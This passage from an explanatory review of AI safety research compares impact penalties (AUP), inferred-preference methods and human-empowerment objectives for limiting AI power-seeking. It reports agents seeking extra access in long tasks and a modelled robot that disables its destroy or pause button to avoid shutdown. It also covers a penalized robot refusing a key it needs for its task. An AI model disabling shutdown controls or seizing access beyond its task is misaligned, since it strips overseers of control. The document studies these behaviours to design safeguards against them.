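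Models sought power more often in longer tasks. They did so in 1.0% of runs that finished within five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20, although confusion may explain part of this increase. No task allowed more than 25 turns. An agent that worked for days would have more time to find a use for extra access, and Azarm and colleagues suggest testing this. The models date from early 2026 or before, so later ones may behave differently.

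### Passwords and empowerment

A penalty on power needs a measure that detects gains in access without a list of what to look for. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested a version of empowerment, the information measure mentioned earlier, that might do this. It was estimated in bits, using only records of what the agent saw and did. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

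In one test, agents had to administer an online shop but were not logged in. The username and password were on a hidden page. An agent running GPT-4o with a short memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure comes from approximation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, probably because a username is useless without the password.

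A password is much like Alice's master key, so getting one is closer to resource acquisition than anything in the AUP experiments. But the agent needed the password for its task. The researchers measured the agent's empowerment but did not penalize it, and they did not test whether an agent would leave a password alone.

The measure also has weaknesses that would matter in a penalty. In a customer-service test, small models scored highly because they made many kinds of invalid request and received many different error messages. A penalty based on the measure would have treated this incompetence as power. Because the measure depends on what the agent actually does, an agent that obtained a password and saved it for later might show little gain in measured power. Attainable utility would count the unused password if it helped with any auxiliary goal.

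### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares AUP with state-inferred preferences on resource acquisition. Turner and colleagues cited the work of Shah and colleagues in 2019 but did not test it, and the SafeLife paper did the same. The RLSP battery experiment involved a resource, but the robot was supposed to take it.

A small gridworld would be enough for a first comparison. Suppose the purple door is locked one time in ten, as before, and a master key hangs nearby. In some versions the key is about to disappear, and in others it stays on its hook. Alice's past varies too: she may have walked past the key and left it, never been able to reach it, or collected other keys like it. RLSP has a feature that counts the keys someone has taken. The earlier calculations predict the following:

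| Situation | AUP, λ = 0.67 | RLSP, task reward counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Alice left the key, and it is about to disappear | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Alice could never reach the key, and it is about to disappear | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Alice collected similar keys, and this one is about to disappear | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Alice left the key, and it will stay on its hook | Takes it | Leaves it |

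The predictions for AUP assume the three household goals used earlier: displaying flowers, dusting and fetching books. In the last row, RLSP restrains the robot better than AUP because AUP's penalty is almost zero for a key that stays available. An experiment that used only disappearing keys would favour AUP.

The researchers would have to measure power in a way that favours neither method. They could calculate POWER using random goals that were not part of AUP's penalty. They should also adjust both methods until the robots earn the same average task reward, since a robot that does nothing will never take a key. Adding a vase and an off-switch would let them record damage, acceptance of shutdown and acquisition separately in the same runs. Comparing AUP with a version that penalises only decreases would show how much of any restraint comes from penalising gains.

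The same comparison would be harder with language-model agents because they rarely seek power in ordinary work. If a method halved the rate of power-seeking that human reviewers confirmed in SysAdmin, from 1.4% to 0.7%, researchers would need about 3,300 independent tasks per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is more tasks than SysAdmin contains. If the agents took unnecessary resources in 20% of tasks, about 200 tasks per method would be enough to detect a fall to 10%.

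Researchers could raise the rate by making extra resources more tempting. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts agents under increasing pressure, in one case by cutting their available processing capacity from nearly full to less than 1%. An agent short of capacity would have a reason to take more, and a test could make another team's idle server available to it. AUP would need an estimate of what the agent could do with the server, while the inference method would need to infer from the state of the system that the server belonged to someone else.

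## What does limiting power cost, and can the two approaches be combined?

AUP penalizes the robot equally for getting a master key whether Alice lends it or the robot steals it from her coat. The formula compares abilities, and the key gives the robot the same abilities either way. Because the penalty doesn't depend on what people want, it also applies to work they want done.

Suppose the purple door in the household example is locked, and Alice offers the robot her key as she leaves so that it can get in. At the default λ of 0.67, the robot receives a penalty of 0.40 for accepting the key and another 0.67 for ending the episode at the door. The total, 1.07, is more than reaching the door is worth (about 0.98), so the robot refuses the key and stays where it is. With λ at 0.5, the total penalty falls to 0.80, and the robot accepts the key and goes to the door. But if Alice had locked the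 door to keep the robot out, the robot would still get the misspecified reward for reaching it, so at the same setting it would take the key from her coat.

If Alice puts the key in the robot's gripper, the robot isn't penalized for having it, because it would have the key even if it did nothing. Designers could make the penalty hinder the robot less by giving it whatever a task needs, but they would have to know what that was beforehand.

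### Well-meaning agents and ambitious tasks

Turner accepts that the penalty hinders well-meaning agents as well as dangerous ones. If people asked a single agent to secure a stable future that fits their values, it would need enough power to stop dangerous rival systems, and AUP would probably rule out any plan that would work.

He argues that AUP agents would still be useful. Even if the primary reward is flawed, an agent rewarded for paperclips will prefer plans that make some. People can also switch off an agent that has not gained power over them. Since AUP penalizes lost abilities, the agent has a reason to avoid behaviour that would make people switch it off. If Alice would shut the robot down immediately for painting the wrong wall, the robot receives a penalty of λ for painting it. But if she would discover the paint a week later, the one-step version gives almost no penalty, as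 with other delayed effects.

Shah doubts that an impact penalty can be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful all at once. The two keys show the difficulty, because only Alice's wishes distinguish the loan from the theft. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, points out that avoiding catastrophe is a lower bar than safety in ordinary use. For example, a penalty might treat lent and stolen keys alike and still stop a robot from taking over the building.

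One participant in discussions of impact measures worried that a slightly wrong penalty could make a good reward worse. They preferred agents that optimize only mildly, but conceded that such an agent might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid.

### Lowering λ until the agent does useful work

A designer who doesn't know the right λ can start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggested this after varying λ in their gridworlds. In the crate gridworld, side effects began to return when λ was small.

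Turner worked out when this procedure is safe in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post under his online name. Each plan has a task score between 0 and 1 and a penalty, which is the discounted total over the whole plan. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

task score − λ × penalty

Suppose doing nothing has a score and penalty of 0. A useful plan has a score of 0.6 and a penalty of 1. A catastrophic plan has a score of 1, because the primary reward is misspecified. The range of λ in which the agent picks the useful plan depends on the penalty for the catastrophe:

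| Penalty for the catastrophic plan | Agent picks the useful plan when λ is |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never |
| 2 | Between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 10 | Between 0.044 and 0.60 |

With a penalty of 10, once the agent becomes useful, the designer can still lower λ more than thirteenfold before the catastrophe becomes the best plan. With a penalty of 2, halving λ from 0.70 to 0.35 would take the agent straight from idle to catastrophic. With a penalty of 1.5, the catastrophe is the first thing the agent does, however slowly the designer lowers λ.

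Turner's general condition multiplies the ratio of the smallest penalty for a catastrophe to the largest penalty for a reasonable plan by the difference in score between the best and worst reasonable plans. If the ratio is 10 and the difference is 0.3, the product is 3, so λ can fall by at least another factor of 3 after the agent is certain to be doing something reasonable.

This works only if the scores have an upper limit. If the primary reward gave the catastrophe a score of 5 instead of 1, the useful plan would be best only for λ between about 0.49 and 0.60, even with a penalty of 10.

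The condition is also relative, so it doesn't give the designer an initial value. Turner suggests starting 1/λ, which acts as an allowance for impact, at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time.

Turner also considered a fixed limit, under which the agent picks the highest-scoring plan whose penalty does not exceed the limit. In the example, the agent would choose the catastrophe as soon as the limit reached 10. If the agent instead subtracts λ times the penalty from the score, it chooses the catastrophe only when 1/λ exceeds 22.5, because the catastrophe adds only 0.4 to the score and 9 to the penalty. Turner proves that the value of 1/λ at which a catastrophe becomes the best plan is never lower than the fixed limit at which it does.

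He admits that a designer would still have to estimate the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable penalties informally. For AUP with random goals, that ratio can be far too low. In the house where a key raises the number of accessible rooms from three to six, the average reward per step rises by one seventh. Since that average can never exceed 1, access to an unlimited number of rooms would raise it by at most one third. If the useful plan needs the key, the penalty for the most extreme gain in access is therefore only about 2.3 times the penalty for the useful plan. With the task scores from the table, the safe values of λ would span only a factor of two. The ratio could be much higher if the useful plan needed no new access.

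### Inferred preferences as an impact measure

A small rearrangement of RLSP's formula shows why, as Krakovna observed in 2019, its inferred weights act as an impact measure. The robot maximizes θ_Alice · f(s) + λ · θ_spec · f(s), and subtracting the constant θ_Alice · f(s₀) does not change which behaviour is best. The result is

λ × (specified reward) − (θ_Alice · f(s₀) − θ_Alice · f(s))

The expression in the last pair of brackets is how much worse the robot has made things for Alice since it arrived, according to the inferred weights. If broken vases have a weight of −2.8, breaking one adds 2.8 to this penalty at every step.

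The penalty can also be negative, so the robot earns a bonus for changes that the inferred weights favour. This addresses the complaint that impact penalties discourage wanted effects. It also avoids Krakovna's problem with air molecules if the designer leaves the molecules out of the features.

The penalty still has a weakness, because it depends on the state and not on what the robot could do in it. The starting-state baseline can also lead to interference. If the robot has inferred that the key belongs on its hook, and Alice takes the key to go out, the robot has a reason to put it back.

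Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a robot should act on inferred tasks at all, since it might do one of those instead of the task Alice had set. They suggested that it could use the inferred reward to tell her about conflicts and ask what she wants. That would help with the two keys only if the robot recognized that taking one might be a problem and asked first.

### Inferred rewards as auxiliary goals

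A designer could instead keep the AUP formula and replace its random goals with rewards inferred from the state. The robot would sample many sets of reward weights that fit the evidence and track how well it could pursue the goal each set defines.

When an inferred preference is part of the reward, it can create an incentive to gain power. The preference for intact vases gave the robot a reason to take the master key and lock out visitors, who had a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the vase at each step.

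The same preference can also serve as an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is whole. With a discount factor of 0.996, the goal's attainable utility is about 72 without the key and nearly 250 with it. If the robot's only chance to take the key is now, taking it incurs a penalty of about 2.5λ, or 1.7 at the default setting, compared with about 0.67 for breaking the vase.

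Using inferred goals in the penalty is untested, but it would make the penalty less sensitive to irrelevant details. The penalty would still not distinguish a loan from a theft, because it would apply to every gain in ability, including a better ability to do what Alice wants. It could also miss more forms of power than a penalty based on random goals. If the evidence in the house concerned only vases, carpets and apples, a second computer might not help the agent achieve any of the inferred goals, and so might incur no penalty.

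### An inferred reward with a separate charge for power

Another design would add the inferred reward to the task reward and subtract an AUP penalty based on random goals. The inferred reward would reward the robot for doing things the designer forgot to mention, and the penalty would apply to options that Alice never had.

The two restraints can reinforce each other. Suppose the key is worth 2 points to the robot's task and Alice has left it on its hook ten times. Neither the inferred weight of −1.63 nor the AUP penalty of 0.40 is enough to stop the robot on its own, but together they subtract 2.03, which is just enough. If Alice could never have reached the key, the robot would still face the AUP penalty of 0.40.

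The two approaches can also work against each other. If Alice had taken similar keys ten times, the inferred weight would be +1.63, which outweighs the AUP penalty even when the key is useless for the task. The designer could raise the penalty, but that would also discourage useful work. Combining the approaches also means choosing two settings, the strength of the specified reward and the size of the AUP penalty.

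Separating Alice's tasks from the conditions she respects while doing them might reduce this conflict. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling her as having several subgoals, or modelling the house as the work of several people with different tasks. Preferences that held across all the tasks would count as conditions. The robot would then learn to spare vases without also learning to collect keys, unless everyone collected them. Neither the combined reward nor this refinement has been tested with a penalty for power.

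### Ranking restraint above the task

A designer could prevent the task from outweighing the penalty by ranking the penalty higher, as Aran Nayebi does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He adapts AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, and ranks this low-impact objective above the task but below deference, access to the off-switch and truthfulness.

Suppose that task rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the designer wants to rule out any avoidable penalty of 0.1 or more. The agent could gain at most 2 on the task, so the weight on low impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task (2/0.1). Lowering the weight on low impact until the agent did more work would break the guarantee. If leaving a key alone had less impact than taking it, and both choices scored equally on the higher objectives, the agent would leave the key even if the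 task were impossible without it.

The penalty in this design also measures power less directly than Turner's does. It compares the expected values of auxiliary functions of the state before and after an action. Nayebi's examples include whether the off-switch works and whether the power supply is intact. An agent that gained computing capacity would incur a penalty only if this changed the expected value of one of the functions.

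The proofs assume that errors in the agent's objectives and planning are limited. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate each objective with current language models, but presents no experiments. He also says that extending the AUP estimate from short chats to agents that work for hours is an open problem.

### The agent's power and people's power

Limiting a robot's abilities differs from protecting Alice's. The table compares AUP with a hypothetical penalty for reducing Alice's abilities, and assumes each event happens within a single step.

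| What the robot does | Robot's abilities | Alice's abilities | AUP | Penalty for reducing Alice's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a spare key while Alice keeps hers | Rise | Unchanged | Charge | No charge |
| Takes Alice's only key | Rise | Fall | Charge | Charge |
| Knocks Alice's only key down a drain, though it could never have used the key | Unchanged | Fall | No charge | Charge |

To connect the two, Turner relies on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which does not cover accidents such as the key in the drain.

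For longer tasks, Nayebi's design adds a separate meter that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. Each action raises it by an amount that the designer has assigned. The agent must not choose an action that raises the expected loss of control more than doing nothing would. The designer must therefore already know which actions threaten control. If the designer assigned a value of zero to taking a key, the meter would not rise when the agent took one.

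Nayebi's guarantee about the meter is weak. If the agent always asks for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, the probability that the meter ever exceeds x in T rounds is at most exp(−x²/(2T)). For x = 0.9 and T = 100, this bound is 99.6%. He also proves that an agent can accept correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a net benefit, he assumes people will switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

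A more radical option is to make people's power the agent's goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot has no task reward. It tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which ones they actually have. The measure for one person is

power = log₂ Σ (probability of reaching the goal)²

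The sum runs over all the person's possible goals. If Alice can choose any of six rooms with certainty, she has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits of power. Locking her out of three of them would reduce her power by one bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain outcomes give her one bit, while four outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success if she tries for it, give her zero bits. When there are several people, the formula gives extra weight to those with the least power.

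Heitzig and Potham tested this in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. AUP would have given the robot no reason to help unless the primary reward included helping her. The test was a small proof of concept with one person, but it shows how an agent can acquire something useful to increase someone else's options.

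Nothing in this objective limits the robot's own power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot doing research might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if people also become more powerful.

The 2026 paper also analyses a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Under most settings of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. If it expects people to pause it too often, or considers its help valuable enough, it disables the pause button as well. Turner and colleagues penalized gains in ability to discourage this kind of self-protection. Adding an AUP penalty to the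 human-power objective might therefore correct this weakness, but this combination is untested too.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an agent could pursue another objective as long as people's power does not fall below its starting level, though they warn that there may be no plan that meets this condition. The condition would allow the robot to take the spare key but not Alice's only one. Applying it would require a good model of what people can do. If the robot wrongly believed that Alice could easily get another key, it would underestimate how much power she would lose if it took hers.

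The 2026 paper also suggests weighting possible goals by what the agent learns about the goals people actually have. Preferences inferred from the state of the world could supply some of these weights, although the paper does not consider this source of evidence and contains no experiments. If a well-kept study suggested that Alice cared about using it, locking her out of it would count as a greater loss than locking her out of an attic she never enters. But the robot might then give too little weight to options she hasn't used yet. A minimum weight on every goal would protect those options, but it would also make the robot less responsive to what Alice currently wants.
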